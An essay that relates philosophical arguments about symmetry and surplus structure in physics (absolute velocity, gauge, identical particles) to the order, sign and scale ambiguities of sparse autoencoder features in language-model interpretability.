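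Baker (2022), in *What Are Symmetries?*, thinks we don't always need to have the invariant theory already to conclude that two descriptions are equivalent. A mathematician before modern number theory could still be confident that 2 + 2 = 4 and 4/2 + 4/2 = 8/2 were equivalent, and that somebody would eventually find a theory of what they have in common. According to Baker, our confidence that two descriptions are equivalent should not exceed our confidence that an acceptable invariant theory exists, but we can be highly confident that one exists before anyone has written it down.

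Dasgupta also discusses an example of Baker's in which the argument could prove too much. Two kinds of particle, Aons and Bons, behave differently only under some rare condition C. If every Aon that never meets C were turned into a Bon, and every such Bon into an Aon, the laws would still hold and nothing would look different. Yet we wouldn't want to say that there's no difference between an Aon and a Bon that never meet C. Dasgupta replies that only a composite property varies here, being an Aon or a Bon outside C, and that we can define it from detectable properties. He therefore restricts his norm to undetectable structure that has no such definition.

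### Redundant and epiphenomenal quantities

The more common version of the argument, which does not rely on detection, is that variant quantities are redundant and that we should not believe in redundant things. Dasgupta rejects it because he can find no meaning of "redundant" that makes both premises true.

If absolute velocities exist, earlier ones help to determine and explain later ones. The rear body in the example moves at 3 metres per second after two seconds because it was moving at 3 metres per second before. In the boosted case it moves at 103 metres per second at both times. So absolute velocity isn't redundant in the sense of making no difference to how things develop, though redundancy of that kind would be a good reason to drop a quantity.

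We could instead call a quantity redundant if we can write down the laws without it. Absolute velocity is redundant in this sense, but it isn't clear why that should be a reason to think it unreal. A theory in physics describes both what there is and how it behaves, and Dasgupta sees no reason why everything in the first description has to appear in the second. Another option is to call a quantity redundant if descriptions that differ only in its values represent the same situation, but we would have to know that absolute velocity is unreal before we could apply this definition to it. He adds that if we could see absolute velocity, we would believe in it, however redundant it was. Any argument against it therefore has to address whether we can detect it.

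He is also dissatisfied with the idea that variant quantities are unreal because they are not objective, where "objective" means the same from every perspective. Acceleration isn't objective in this sense, since a body that accelerates in one coordinate system is at rest in another that accelerates along with it. Yet Newton's bucket suggests that acceleration is real.

In *The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference*, Baker (2022) proposes a more careful version of the first idea. Variant quantities are epiphenomenal because they have no effect on how the *invariant* ones develop, and believing in epiphenomenal quantities is a serious theoretical vice. In the example, adding 100 metres per second changed the later velocities but not the later distance. Invariant quantities do affect variant ones, since gravity depends on masses and distances and changes absolute velocities.

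Dasgupta's counterexample doesn't affect this version, because it only shows that absolute velocities influence other absolute velocities. But a believer in absolute velocity can ask why a quantity has to influence invariant quantities in particular. One possible answer is that those are the ones we can observe, but then the argument relies on undetectability again. If the answer is just that theories are better without quantities that don't influence invariant ones, Baker's argument is independent of Dasgupta's, but its strength depends on how bad we think it is for a theory to include them.

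### What counts as a symmetry

So far we have taken a symmetry to be a transformation after which the laws still hold. Belot (2013), in *Symmetry and Equivalence*, shows that this definition is too broad if solutions connected by a symmetry always represent the same situation. Take any two solutions of a theory's equations, such as one where a planet circles a star forever and one where it flies off into space. A transformation that swaps these two and leaves all the others alone turns solutions into solutions, so it counts as a symmetry. The planet in orbit and the planet flying away would then be the same situation. Since we could have picked any two solutions, they would all be equivalent, and the theory would be useless.

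Belot calls this the "Fruitless Definition" of symmetry. Allowing only smooth transformations, to exclude his swap, hardly helps. In Newton's theory of three gravitating particles, for example, the solutions form a smooth space with 18 dimensions, one for each component of the particles' positions and velocities at a given moment. We can smoothly deform this space to carry any solution to any other.

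A better definition has to require that a symmetry preserve something more than the laws. Dasgupta sorts the candidates by what they add.

*Formal* definitions use only mathematics. A typical one requires that transforming a state and then letting it evolve give the same result as doing the two in reverse order. Physicists mostly use definitions like these, but these don't fit the argument well. Baker recounts two of Belot's examples. If a symmetry has to preserve the Hamiltonian, the function that gives a system's energy, then boosts are not symmetries, because they change kinetic energy. If it has to preserve the Lagrangian, which is based on the difference between kinetic and potential energy, then symmetries connect all solutions for a weight on an ideal spring, so a weight that hangs still would be in the same situation as one that bounces.

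*Ontic* definitions list physical quantities that every symmetry must preserve, such as the distances between bodies. Dasgupta objects that we often need symmetries to find out what belongs on the list. A physicist 150 years ago would have included spatial distance, which the symmetries of special relativity change. If she had made it part of the definition, she could never have learned from those symmetries that spatial distance isn't fundamental.

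*Epistemic* definitions require a symmetry to preserve how things look, or which observation reports are correct. We can accept or reject a report such as "The trolley travelled two metres" without deciding what space and time are ultimately like. Dasgupta favours this approach because it guarantees that variant quantities are undetectable.

Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, doubts that we can settle what is observable before we have interpreted the theory. Suppose symmetries must preserve the truth of observation reports, and someone counts "My only firecracker went off at p" as such a report, where p is a particular point of spacetime. Then moving everything three feet to the right is not a symmetry, because it makes the report false. We could reply that nobody can observe which point of spacetime is which, but that is the sort of thing we hoped to learn from symmetries.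 Fletcher suggests that we instead adjust our views about observation and our interpretation of the theory in light of each other until they fit.

Read and Møller-Nielsen worry instead that if "symmetry" partly means "transformation that makes no observable difference", the argument only tells us not to believe in undetectable things, and the notion of symmetry adds nothing to it. They compare this to explaining why inductive reasoning is rational by saying that this is what we mean by "rational". Physicists define their symmetries without mentioning observation, and the puzzle was why symmetries defined that way should be a guide to reality. It is a substantive discovery that some of them connect situations no one could tell apart.

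Read and Møller-Nielsen would rather keep several ontic definitions and show in each case that the transformation makes no observable difference. They think Dasgupta exaggerates the circularity, because we can start with an incomplete list of preserved quantities and revise it later. Baker, whose own account has the same feature, accepts that the concept of symmetry is redundant but considers it a useful way of grouping a family of good inferences.

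Both sides agree that the equations alone don't settle the question, which is the point that matters most for features. Someone also has to show that the transformed situation would look the same. Hall and Murgueitio Ramírez (2024), in *Symmetries and Representation*, find that symmetries don't seem to guarantee this in general, so we can't assume it in a new case. Dasgupta himself is unsure about multiplying every mass in the universe by the same number. We know from train journeys what a boost feels like, but no one has lived in surroundings that differ from ours only in the scale of their masses.

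### Determinism and gauge

Redefining symmetry would not satisfy John Earman, a philosopher of physics whose earlier work helped popularize the inference. In *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*, he argues that the inference is secure for gauge symmetries but that there is no good motive for it elsewhere.

The motive in the case of gauge is determinism. We can add the gradient of any smooth function α of space and time to the electromagnetic potential, and the new potential will still satisfy Maxwell's equations. If we choose an α that is zero until noon and not zero afterwards, the old and new potentials agree until noon and differ in the afternoon. If the potential described something real, the whole state of the world until noon, together with the laws, would not determine what happened next. Baker, who agrees that this is an important reason to regard gauge-related states as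 equivalent, notes that the theory wouldn't even give us probabilities. By contrast, when there are no charges, the values of the electric and magnetic fields at noon determine their values at all later times. We therefore get determinism back by treating the potentials as surplus.

A boost can't cause indeterminism, because it adds the same velocity at all times and so can't change later states while leaving earlier ones unchanged. A theory with absolute velocities is therefore deterministic, and determinism is no reason to reject them.

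Earman makes the contrast clearer with a toy theory, adapted from the physicist Carlo Rovelli, about particles on a line. Its laws involve only the velocities of neighbouring particles relative to each other, so we can replace every position xₙ by

xₙ + f(t)

where f is any smooth function of time. Suppose two particles are at 0 and 10 metres and are moving apart at 2 metres per second. One second later they might be at 0 and 12 metres, or at 500 and 512. The laws do not decide between these, but they do determine that the particles will be 12 metres apart. Here we have a reason to think that only the distance is real, and we would not have it if f had to be a constant velocity multiplied by time.

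Earman also objects to treating boosts and similar transformations as mere redescription on the basis of Emmy Noether's proof that continuous symmetries lead to conservation laws. The laws that follow from symmetries of space and time, such as the conservation of energy and momentum, are informative about the world, whereas those that follow from gauge symmetries are trivial. If the symmetries of space and time only reflected redundancy in our descriptions, it would be hard to explain why they lead to substantial laws.

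Keeping only the invariants may also leave too little. Observers who move relative to each other measure different electric and magnetic fields. Everything they agree on about the fields E and B at a point is a function of B² − E² and the dot product E·B. Both quantities are zero for a plane wave of light, however bright, just as they are when there is no field. Yet physicists routinely measure electric fields, for instance by finding the force on a small charge at rest. One could reply that they are measuring the field *relative to an observer*, which is invariant. Earman says that this reply "changes the game", because it moves a variant quantity to the invariant side by describing it differently.

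The inference can have strange results for discrete symmetries, which do not come in degrees. Suppose the laws work equally well in both directions of time. A history of the twentieth century run backwards would then satisfy them too. If both histories described the same reality, the Second World War would still have come between the First World War and the Korean War, but there would be no fact about whether the First World War came before the Korean War.

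Earman agrees that there is no absolute velocity, but his reason is that modern theories of space and time contain no standard of absolute rest and the laws don't need one, rather than that velocity varies under boosts. He thinks absolute velocity can't be measured because there is nothing to measure. Dasgupta would ask why the lack of need is a reason for disbelief, so they still disagree about which principle is basic. The objections are strongest against the claim that symmetry *always* signals redundancy. Earman describes Dasgupta's own endorsement as cautious and hedged, and its restriction to undetectable quantities protects it from some objections, such as the one about the brightness of light, which is detectable.

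Earman also admits that the line between gauge and other symmetries is less firm than he would like. One can rewrite Maxwell's theory to treat the geometry of spacetime as another field, with an extra equation that forces it to be flat. Arbitrary smooth rearrangements of spacetime points then become symmetries, and by his test they count as gauge. This looks like a mathematical trick, but he concedes that something has gone wrong if what counts as gauge depends on what we call a trick. He suggests removing the freedom that would spoil determinism, finding the smallest set of remaining variables that develop deterministically, and assuming for now that they are real. We should then try to explain how someone could measure them, and think again if we can't.

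### The argument restated for features

The residual group of reorderings, sign flips and rescalings allows a similar argument about the features of a network:

1. The statistics of a layer's activation vectors are all the evidence there is about its features.
2. The order, sign and scale of the features vary under transformations that leave these statistics unchanged.
3. So order, sign and scale are undetectable.
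4. So there is probably no fact about which feature comes first, which way it points or how large its coefficient is.

Someone who rejects the conclusion but accepts the rest of the argument has to believe in something like absolute velocity. In the two-feature example, we can write the contribution (6,0) to the activation vector (5,−1) as 3 times (2,0) or as 6 times (1,0). A believer in absolute scale would insist that either 3 or 6 is the true strength of the feature, although we could not determine which from any activation vector.

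If we grant the premises, undetectability is easier to infer here than in physics. Any procedure for finding features takes activation vectors as its input. These vectors, such as (5,−1), are the same whichever description is true, so the procedure gives the same answer in both cases. For example, a sparse autoencoder that fixes every direction at length one would give a coefficient of 6 even if the true coefficient were 3. The evidence is a list of numbers that both descriptions reproduce exactly, so we don't need to consider how things look to an observer, and the dispute about epistemic definitions hardly matters.

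Comon's theorem limits what can remain hidden, which the argument about velocity doesn't do. Where the theorem's conditions hold, enough data would settle everything about the features except their order, sign and scale.

However, the second premise is weaker than it looks because it faces a version of Belot's problem. If a transformation only has to preserve the sum x = As, all invertible dictionaries are equivalent and no individual direction is real. Only assumptions about the coefficients, such as independence, narrow the freedom to the residual group. If we also assume that coefficients can't be negative, the argument no longer applies to sign.

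In physics, the corresponding assumptions are laws supported by a great deal of evidence, whereas independence is a modelling choice and is probably false for features of text. Two researchers with the same activations but different assumptions could reach different conclusions about what is unreal. I think this is a reason to state such conclusions conditionally, as claims about what a given set of assumptions leaves open.

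Stated this way, the argument still implies that nobody who assumes independence can treat a feature's sign as something found in the data.

Earman's motive doesn't apply here, because the residual group contains no arbitrary functions of time or of anything that plays the role of time. Suppose a researcher settles the order, signs and lengths of her directions on the first thousand inputs. If the dictionary is square and invertible, s = A⁻¹x then determines the coefficients on the next input. To produce a failure of determinism like the one in electromagnetism, she would need a transformation that did nothing on the first thousand inputs and doubled a coefficient from then on. But she would then also have to halve the corresponding direction after the first thousand inputs, so she would no longer have a single dictionary.

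By Earman's standard, the residual group belongs with boosts and time reversal, because reorderings and sign flips are discrete and a rescaling uses one fixed number per feature for all inputs. The comparison with gauge symmetry is therefore weakest in the respect that best supports calling something surplus.

His other objections are less serious here. Noether's theorem applies to laws of motion that follow from a Lagrangian, and a dictionary has none, so there are no conservation laws to explain. There are also enough invariants. Every transformation in the group preserves the features' contributions, apart from their order, and these contributions add up to the whole activation vector. Describing a layer by its unordered contributions therefore loses no information about the activations that the original description contained, and it gives us the kind of alternative that Newton lacked.

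Baker's version of the argument also carries over. The next layer receives x, which is the same under every description in the orbit, so writing a contribution as 3 times (2,0) or as 6 times (1,0) makes no difference to anything the network computes afterwards.

The premise about evidence is the weakest. Even if we look only at activations, we have to distinguish what we can't learn from a particular set of recordings from what we couldn't learn from any recording. If two features always occur together in the recorded texts, we can't separate them using those recordings, but a new text might contain one without the other. They are like an Aon and a Bon that have not yet met condition C, and it would be a mistake to conclude that there is only one feature.

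More importantly, activations occur inside a network whose weights researchers can read and whose later layers they can study. Those layers may, for instance, respond to a contribution along (1,1) but not to one along (−1,−1). Finding this would be like discovering that a body's mass depends on its absolute velocity. The symmetry would still hold for the original statistics, but it would no longer show that the difference between a direction and its opposite is undetectable. A similar discovery about order is much harder to imagine, since a feature's column number exists only in the researcher's dictionary.

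## Order: feature labels and identical particles

Researchers usually refer to a feature by its column number in the dictionary. If feature 7 responds to French text and feature 12 to legal text, we can swap the two columns, and feature 7 will then respond to legal text. Peter and Søgaard (2025) spell out in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* that we must also swap the features' encoder vectors and the constants that the encoder adds. The coefficients then have the same values in a new order, and the autoencoder rebuilds every activation vector exactly as before. The French feature keeps its direction, its coefficient on every text and its contribution.

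Each feature's number depends on chance, because training starts from random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore say that an autoencoder and a copy with its features reordered contain the same features.

This seems clear without support from physics. But physicists make a similar claim about electrons, where it has measurable consequences, and philosophers still disagree about what the claim means.

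### Counting identical particles

All electrons have the same mass, charge and amount of spin. To show why this matters, French and Rickles, in *Understanding Permutation Symmetry*, imagine two balls, a and b, in a box with a left and a right half. There are four possible arrangements: a on the left and b on the right, the reverse, both on the left, and both on the right. If these are equally likely, the chance of finding one ball in each half is 1/2.

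Photons are bosons, a class of particles for which the first two arrangements count as one. That leaves three, so the chance of finding one in each half falls to 1/3. Electrons are fermions, the other class, which can't share a state, so the only possible arrangement has one in each half. Experiments agree with the quantum way of counting.

The usual mathematics of identical particles starts with labels. Physicists give particle 1 and particle 2 a space of possible states each, combine the two spaces, and keep only the combined states that stay the same when the labels are swapped (for bosons) or change only by an overall sign with no observable effect (for fermions). Redhead and Teller (1991), in *Particles, particle labels, and quanta*, argue that the labels bring surplus structure into quantum mechanics. In their view, quanta cannot bear labels, and there is no fact about whether two of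 them have changed places. They prefer the formalism of Fock space, which specifies only how many quanta are in each state.

French and Rickles also see surplus structure here, and point out that it often indicates gauge freedom. With three or more particles, the labelled formalism allows kinds of particle that are neither bosons nor fermions, and nobody has observed any. But French and Rickles deny that permutation invariance by itself shows that particles aren't individuals. We would get the same counts if each electron were an individual and some combined states were inaccessible to electrons.

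Redhead and Teller therefore need a further reason for their view, and they say that it fits better with quantum field theory. The philosopher Darrin Belousek objected that appealing to such considerations makes the question a matter of convention, and Teller and Redhead (2000) replied in *Is indistinguishability in quantum mechanics conventional?* Goyal (2026) writes in *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts* that there is still no consensus, and suggests that two electrons in separate traps are actual parts of a system but that the electrons in a helium atom are only potential parts.

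### Picking particles out by their states

Caulton (2014), in *Qualitative Individuation in permutation-invariant quantum mechanics*, treats permutation invariance as a redundancy in the description, like gauge symmetry. He insists that it means more than that we could have numbered the particles differently. We can number any objects differently, so this could hardly explain why photons are found in separate halves of a box less often than balls are. He infers that the labels represent nothing, since this best explains the success of the quantum rules.

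Many physicists and philosophers agree that the labels have no physical meaning but still use them as names for particles. If the labels name particles, then all the electrons in a system must be in the same state, each spread over all the places where any of them might be. It is then hard to see how electrons could ever behave like classical particles, which have separate positions.

Caulton instead picks particles out by their states. If one electron is in a laboratory in Paris and another is in Tokyo, we can talk about "the electron in Paris" without deciding whether it is number 1 or number 2. This works if the two descriptions exclude each other and exactly one particle fits each. He shows that the mathematics is then equivalent to that of two particles of different kinds. He concludes that two electrons can always be told apart by their states. Two bosons usually can too, unless they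 are in exactly the same state, in which case nothing distinguishes them even though there are still two.

### Why features are easier to tell apart

A feature's direction is the same on every input, so it is a permanent property, like a particle's mass or charge. The features for French and legal text have different directions, so they are more like an electron and a proton than like two electrons.

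We can check this by counting. Let the French direction be a₁ and the legal direction a₂, and let each coefficient be 0 or 1. The possible activation vectors are 0, a₁, a₂ and a₁ + a₂. "Only French" and "only legal" are different vectors, so there are four arrangements, as there were for the balls. Exchanging the coefficients but not the directions changes the activation vector, while exchanging both changes only the numbering. We can't make this distinction for photons, because they have no permanent properties to hold fixed while we exchange their states.

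Reordering a dictionary is therefore an example of the truism that Caulton sets aside. It leaves the activation vector unchanged because the order in which we add features doesn't matter, and we can't infer from this which vectors we will find. So calling the labels surplus is safer here than in physics, but we learn less from it and gain no reason to doubt that features are individuals.

Two features also cannot share all their properties, as two bosons can. If they had the same direction a, their contributions would add up to a(s₁ + s₂), the contribution of a single feature. If they had the same coefficient s on every input, the total would be (a₁ + a₂)s, which is also the contribution of a single feature. Two photons in the same state are measurably different from one photon, but we could not distinguish two such features from one using the activations. Comon's theorem excludes both cases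 because it requires an invertible dictionary and independent coefficients. Any two features we can recover under the theorem therefore differ both in direction and in the inputs on which they are strong.

### Mirror-image features

The comparison with particles is closest when two features play symmetric roles. Suppose their directions are (1,0) and (0,1), and their coefficients are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The activation vectors then fill a square. Swapping the two entries of every vector reflects the square in its diagonal, which leaves the square unchanged. The two features' coefficients also have the same distribution.

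We could still say that one of them points along (1,0), but this depends on how the entries of the activation vector are numbered. If we use only lengths, angles and frequencies, every description that fits one feature also fits the other.

Philosophers call two things weakly discernible if some relation holds between them that neither has to itself. French and Rickles report that Simon Saunders applied this idea to a pair of electrons with opposite spins. On the usual view, which Caulton rejects, neither electron in such a pair has a spin direction that the other lacks, but each electron's spin is opposite to the other's and not to its own. In the same way, each mirror-image feature is at right angles to the other and not to itself. A common worry is that a relation between two things can't explain why there are two, because it presupposes them. This matters less for features, since we have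 a separate reason to count two. A single feature could only produce activation vectors along a line, and these vectors fill a square.

A researcher also has the activations on individual sentences, not just their overall distribution. If the activation vector on some sentence is (0.8, 0.1), "the feature that is stronger on this sentence" picks out the one with coefficient 0.8 without using a column number, just as "the electron in Paris" picks out an electron without using a particle number.

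To prevent this, we would have to assume that every input has a mirror twin and that the researcher can't tell which twin she is looking at. An image network trained on photographs and their reflections comes close to meeting the first condition, but she can still point to one photograph. If she couldn't, the question of which feature was which would have no answer. She could still say that there were two features, and describe their directions and coefficients as an unordered pair.

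### Ordering conventions

A computer has to store features in some order, and a meaningful order is convenient. Peter and Søgaard wanted to cut a dictionary down to its first few thousand columns while losing as little accuracy as possible, so they compared sorting the features by how often they were active with sorting them by their mean squared coefficient. Sorting by mean squared coefficient worked better at every size.

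The two rules can disagree. A feature active on 10% of inputs, always with coefficient 1, has a mean square of 0.1, while one active on 1% of inputs, always with coefficient 10, has a mean square of 1. The second rule also requires a convention for the lengths of the directions, because halving a direction's length doubles the feature's coefficients and quadruples its mean square.

Both rules are forms of gauge fixing, and both give unstable orderings when features nearly tie. Suppose one feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens and the next on 990. In another sample of the same size, each count would typically differ from its expected value by about 30, so the order could easily reverse and the features would swap numbers even though neither had changed.

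Ties in activation count are common. The largest dictionary that Peter and Søgaard examined had about 65,000 features, with at most 256 active on each of 100,000 tokens, so there were at most 25.6 million activations. Since n different counts require at least 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) activations, 25.6 million activations allow only about 7,150 different counts. Most features must therefore have had the same count as another feature.

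Caulton mentions a similar rule for two particles on a line, where the leftmost one is called number 1. This rule doesn't settle the numbering when both are at the same point, and the particles exchange numbers if one overtakes the other.

No rule can avoid such jumps entirely. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that we can sort plain numbers without jumps, but no continuous rule can order vectors with two or more entries, even if the vectors are all different. For example, two vectors can be drawn as arrows that start at the same point on the floor and end at opposite ends of a short stick held level above that point. If the stick slowly rotates by half a turn, the arrows never coincide, and they end up in each other's original positions. A rule without jumps would have to keep the number 1 on the same arrow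 throughout. But the pair is the same as at the start, so the rule must also put the number 1 in its original position, which the other arrow now occupies. Sorting by frequency avoids this problem only as long as no two frequencies are ever equal.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, build the order into training. Their autoencoder has to rebuild activation vectors from its first feature alone, from its first two, and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. They state a theorem that under ideal conditions the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency. The theorem allows ties, but the last step of the proof assumes that only one order fits the frequencies, which is false if two features are equally frequent. The training also favors the features that most reduce squared error, and these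 need not be the most frequent. If the two features in the example above were at right angles, the rare one with coefficient 10 would come first.

The method makes the order more reproducible. In a simulation with 100 true features, the rank correlation between the learned order and the true one (1 means identical) was 0.73, compared with 0.02 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between separate training runs was close to 0.8. However, the features themselves matched less closely on average than in two designs with a looser order.

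### Matching two dictionaries

To compare the order of two dictionaries, we need to know which features correspond. Column numbers don't help, so researchers usually match features by similarity. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, making the total similarity as large as possible.

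Suppose one dictionary contains features A and B, the other contains C and D, and the similarities are as follows:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Both A and B are most similar to C, but only one of them can be paired with it. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 1.10, and pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses the second. Such conflicts seem to have little effect in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of matched features overlapped by about 98% whether or not they allowed two features to share a partner.

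If one dictionary is a shuffled copy of the other, the algorithm undoes the shuffle and every matched pair has a similarity of 1. Dictionaries from separate training runs usually differ by more than their order, but the algorithm still gives every feature a partner. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, it paired a feature for definite articles and other common words in legal language with a feature for punctuation and short connecting words, at a similarity of only 0.27. They therefore match the features twice, once by their encoder vectors and once by their directions, and count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7.

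Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions under which matching succeeds as the amount of data grows. The most important is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features, possibly in a different order. To guarantee that the two matchings agree, they also assume that the best pairing is better than every other by a fixed margin, which rules out ties. Even then, both matchings can give a feature the same partner when neither similarity is high, so their agreement does not show that the paired features closely resemble each other.

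Matching also presupposes that we know what makes two features similar. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that comparing features by direction and by coefficients can give completely different results. Two features can have the same direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but proportional coefficients on every input. In experiments on an image model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched features both by direction and by their average coefficients on 50,000 images, and ranked the methods it compared in the same order either way. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that both ways of matching paired the same features.

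The disagreement matters when one dictionary splits a feature that the other keeps whole. Suppose the two new features have the same direction as the original, but the first replaces it on inputs that account for three quarters of its summed squared coefficients, and the second replaces it on the rest. Both match the original equally well by direction, but a one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with it. Suvorikova and colleagues instead let a feature divide its weight among several partners, so three quarters of the original's weight would go to the first new feature and a quarter to the second.

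For dictionaries from different models, even the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other may be meaningless, because the models' activation vectors need not have corresponding entries. We can then compare only relations within each dictionary. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a matching meant to preserve these relations, so that clusters of features in one dictionary correspond to clusters in the other. But if two features of equal length make the same angles with all the others, exchanging their partners doesn't change the score. To choose between the two matchings, we would have to look at the inputs that activate the features.

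## Sign: a direction and its opposite

Matching features by cosine fails when one dictionary contains a feature with its sign reversed. The directions (1,1) and (−1,−1) have a cosine of −1, the lowest possible value, even though the feature contributes the same amount to every activation vector under both descriptions. Researchers can avoid this by ignoring the sign of the cosine. That is harmless when a direction and its opposite differ only in notation, which is true of some features but not others.

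### Symmetric and skewed coefficients

Suppose a feature's coefficient is −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, independently of the other features. The coefficient and its negative then have the same distribution. Reversing the signs of both the direction and the coefficient always leaves the activation vectors unchanged, and in this case it also leaves all the coefficient's statistics unchanged. Even someone who knew the true distribution of every coefficient would have no reason to prefer one direction to its opposite. She could choose the sign that makes the coefficient positive on a particular sentence, but a different sentence might lead her to the other choice.

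Standard algorithms for independent component analysis usually don't determine a source's sign either. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, examines one that improves an initial guess step by step. With the functions people normally use in it, whether the algorithm stays at a solution depends on averages that are the same for a source and its negative, so the sign it returns depends on where it starts. In *Hierarchical Probabilistic Model for Blind Source Separation via Legendre Transformation* (2019), six runs of the popular FastICA algorithm on the same data all failed to return the correct sign, which was defined only because the experimenters already knew the sources.

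If the coefficients on an axis have a longer tail on one side, that side can be made positive by convention. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied independent component analysis to word embeddings and reversed any axis on which the coefficients, which had an average of zero, had a negative average cube. Most words score close to zero on an axis and a few score very high, so it is easy to see where the long tail is. "Ferrari", for example, scores high on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

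Preferring positive tails to negative ones is an arbitrary choice, but the tail's location in activation space doesn't depend on it. Let *a* be the feature's direction and *m* the average cube of its coefficient. Reversing the feature's sign changes the sign of both *m* and *a*, so the vector *ma* stays the same. The convention chooses the sign for which *a* points the same way as *ma*.

This stops working as the skewness approaches zero. Take a feature that has coefficient 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest. After we subtract the average, which is p, the average cube is

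p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

This is 0.072 for p = 0.1, zero for p = 0.5 and negative for larger p. If p is 0.499, a sample of 10,000 tokens will contain about 4,990 with the feature, give or take 50. In roughly four samples out of ten the count will exceed 5,000, and the convention will give the opposite sign.

A distribution can have zero skewness without being symmetric. Suppose the coefficient is −1 on seven of every 14 inputs, −4 on two and 3 on five. The coefficients sum to zero and so do their cubes, so the skewness is zero, but the distribution is not symmetric. We could still fix the sign by requiring the value furthest from zero to be positive. Some convention of this kind will work unless the distribution is symmetric.

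### Non-negative coefficients and the baseline

Most sparse autoencoders don't need a convention for choosing a feature's sign, because they don't allow negative coefficients. Suppose a feature has direction (1,1) and coefficients between 0 and 3. Reversing the sign would give it direction (−1,−1) and coefficients between −3 and 0, but its contributions would still lie on the (1,1) side of the origin. Requiring non-negative coefficients makes the direction point the same way as the contributions, so in these autoencoders the sign reflects something about the activations.

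It does so only relative to a baseline. Autoencoders usually add a constant vector b to the sum of the contributions, and if a coefficient s lies between 0 and 1, then

b + as = (b + a) + (−a)(1 − s)

Both sides have a non-negative coefficient. If the coefficient on the left measures how much French a text contains, the one on the right measures how much French is missing, with French as the normal case. Forré counts such shifts among the unavoidable ambiguities, along with order, sign and scale.

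The penalty on activity can favor one description over the other. If French is present on 60% of inputs and the feature has coefficient 1 when active, its average coefficient is 0.6 if it represents the presence of French and 0.4 if it represents the absence, so the second description has the lower penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) solves this problem for any quantity that varies along a single line. When the penalty is small, the best baseline is the median, since no other point has a smaller average distance to the data.

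If more than half of the inputs share the lowest value, the median is that value and one feature is enough. Otherwise the median usually lies between the extremes, and the best dictionary has two features that point in opposite directions. Suppose a quantity is −1, 0 or 1, each on a third of inputs. With the baseline at −1, a single feature needs coefficients of 0, 1 and 2, which average 1. With the baseline at 0, the coefficients of two opposite features sum to only 2/3 on average. Dorrell proved that two features are always enough, even when some values form a distant cluster.

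Such pairs occur in trained autoencoders. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of the language model Gemma 2 2B that are active unusually often, on more than 10% of tokens. For each feature, they looked for a partner whose direction and encoder vector were both nearly opposite. They multiplied the cosine between the two directions by the cosine between the two encoder vectors, so a perfectly opposed pair scores 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

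To test whether these features were an accident of training, they removed the subspace the features spanned from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no features that were active as often. The activations therefore seem to contain quantities that are rarely zero, and the autoencoder uses two features for each because a feature's activation can't be negative. One such pair closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, which can be high or low.

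### AbsTopK

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that splitting a quantity between two features is a defect and propose allowing negative coefficients. An ordinary TopK autoencoder computes a number for each feature and keeps the k largest. AbsTopK keeps the k furthest from zero, with their signs. If the numbers are 2, −3, 0.5 and 1 and k is 2, TopK keeps 2 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 2 and −3. In one example, a single AbsTopK feature was positive for sentences containing "man" and negative when "woman" replaced it.

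AbsTopK makes the sign of a feature ambiguous again. If we reverse the signs of a feature's encoder vector, encoder bias and direction, the feature's value changes sign but keeps its magnitude. AbsTopK therefore selects the same features and reconstructs the same activation vector. The training objective is the same whether "man" or "woman" is at the positive end of a feature.

In return, AbsTopK removes a different ambiguity, which arises when a dictionary contains both a and −a. Coefficients of 3 and 0 on these directions give the same sum as coefficients of 5 and 2. Because the two directions are linearly dependent, the dictionary fails the classical test for a unique sparse description even when only one feature is active at a time. Nelson and colleagues therefore list opposed features among the main obstacles to identifiable autoencoders. They use AbsTopK to avoid such pairs and say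 it also reduces reconstruction error. Zhu and colleagues found it more accurate than TopK in most of their settings.

Zhu and colleagues also ran six tests of how useful the features are, on eight layers from four language models. AbsTopK did best on all eight layers in the two tests that measure how well one can remove or change one concept without disturbing others, but Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, mention a 2026 audit that questioned the reliability of both tests. In each of the other four tests, an older design did at least as well as AbsTopK on two of the layers.

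### Two poles, or present and absent

Some quantities seem to have two poles, while others are simply present or absent. Pressure, for example, can be too high or too low, with a normal value in between, so a single coefficient that can be positive or negative describes it well. Which pole gets the plus sign is a convention. A text can contain French or not, but French has no opposite, so a non-negative coefficient describes it better. The feature's direction is the way the activation vector moves when French appears.

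A negative coefficient may only mean that a feature is absent, so it doesn't by itself show that a quantity has two poles. Independent component analysis usually starts by subtracting the average from the data. A feature present on 10% of inputs, with coefficient 1, then has a coefficient of 0.9 where it is present and −0.1 where it is absent.

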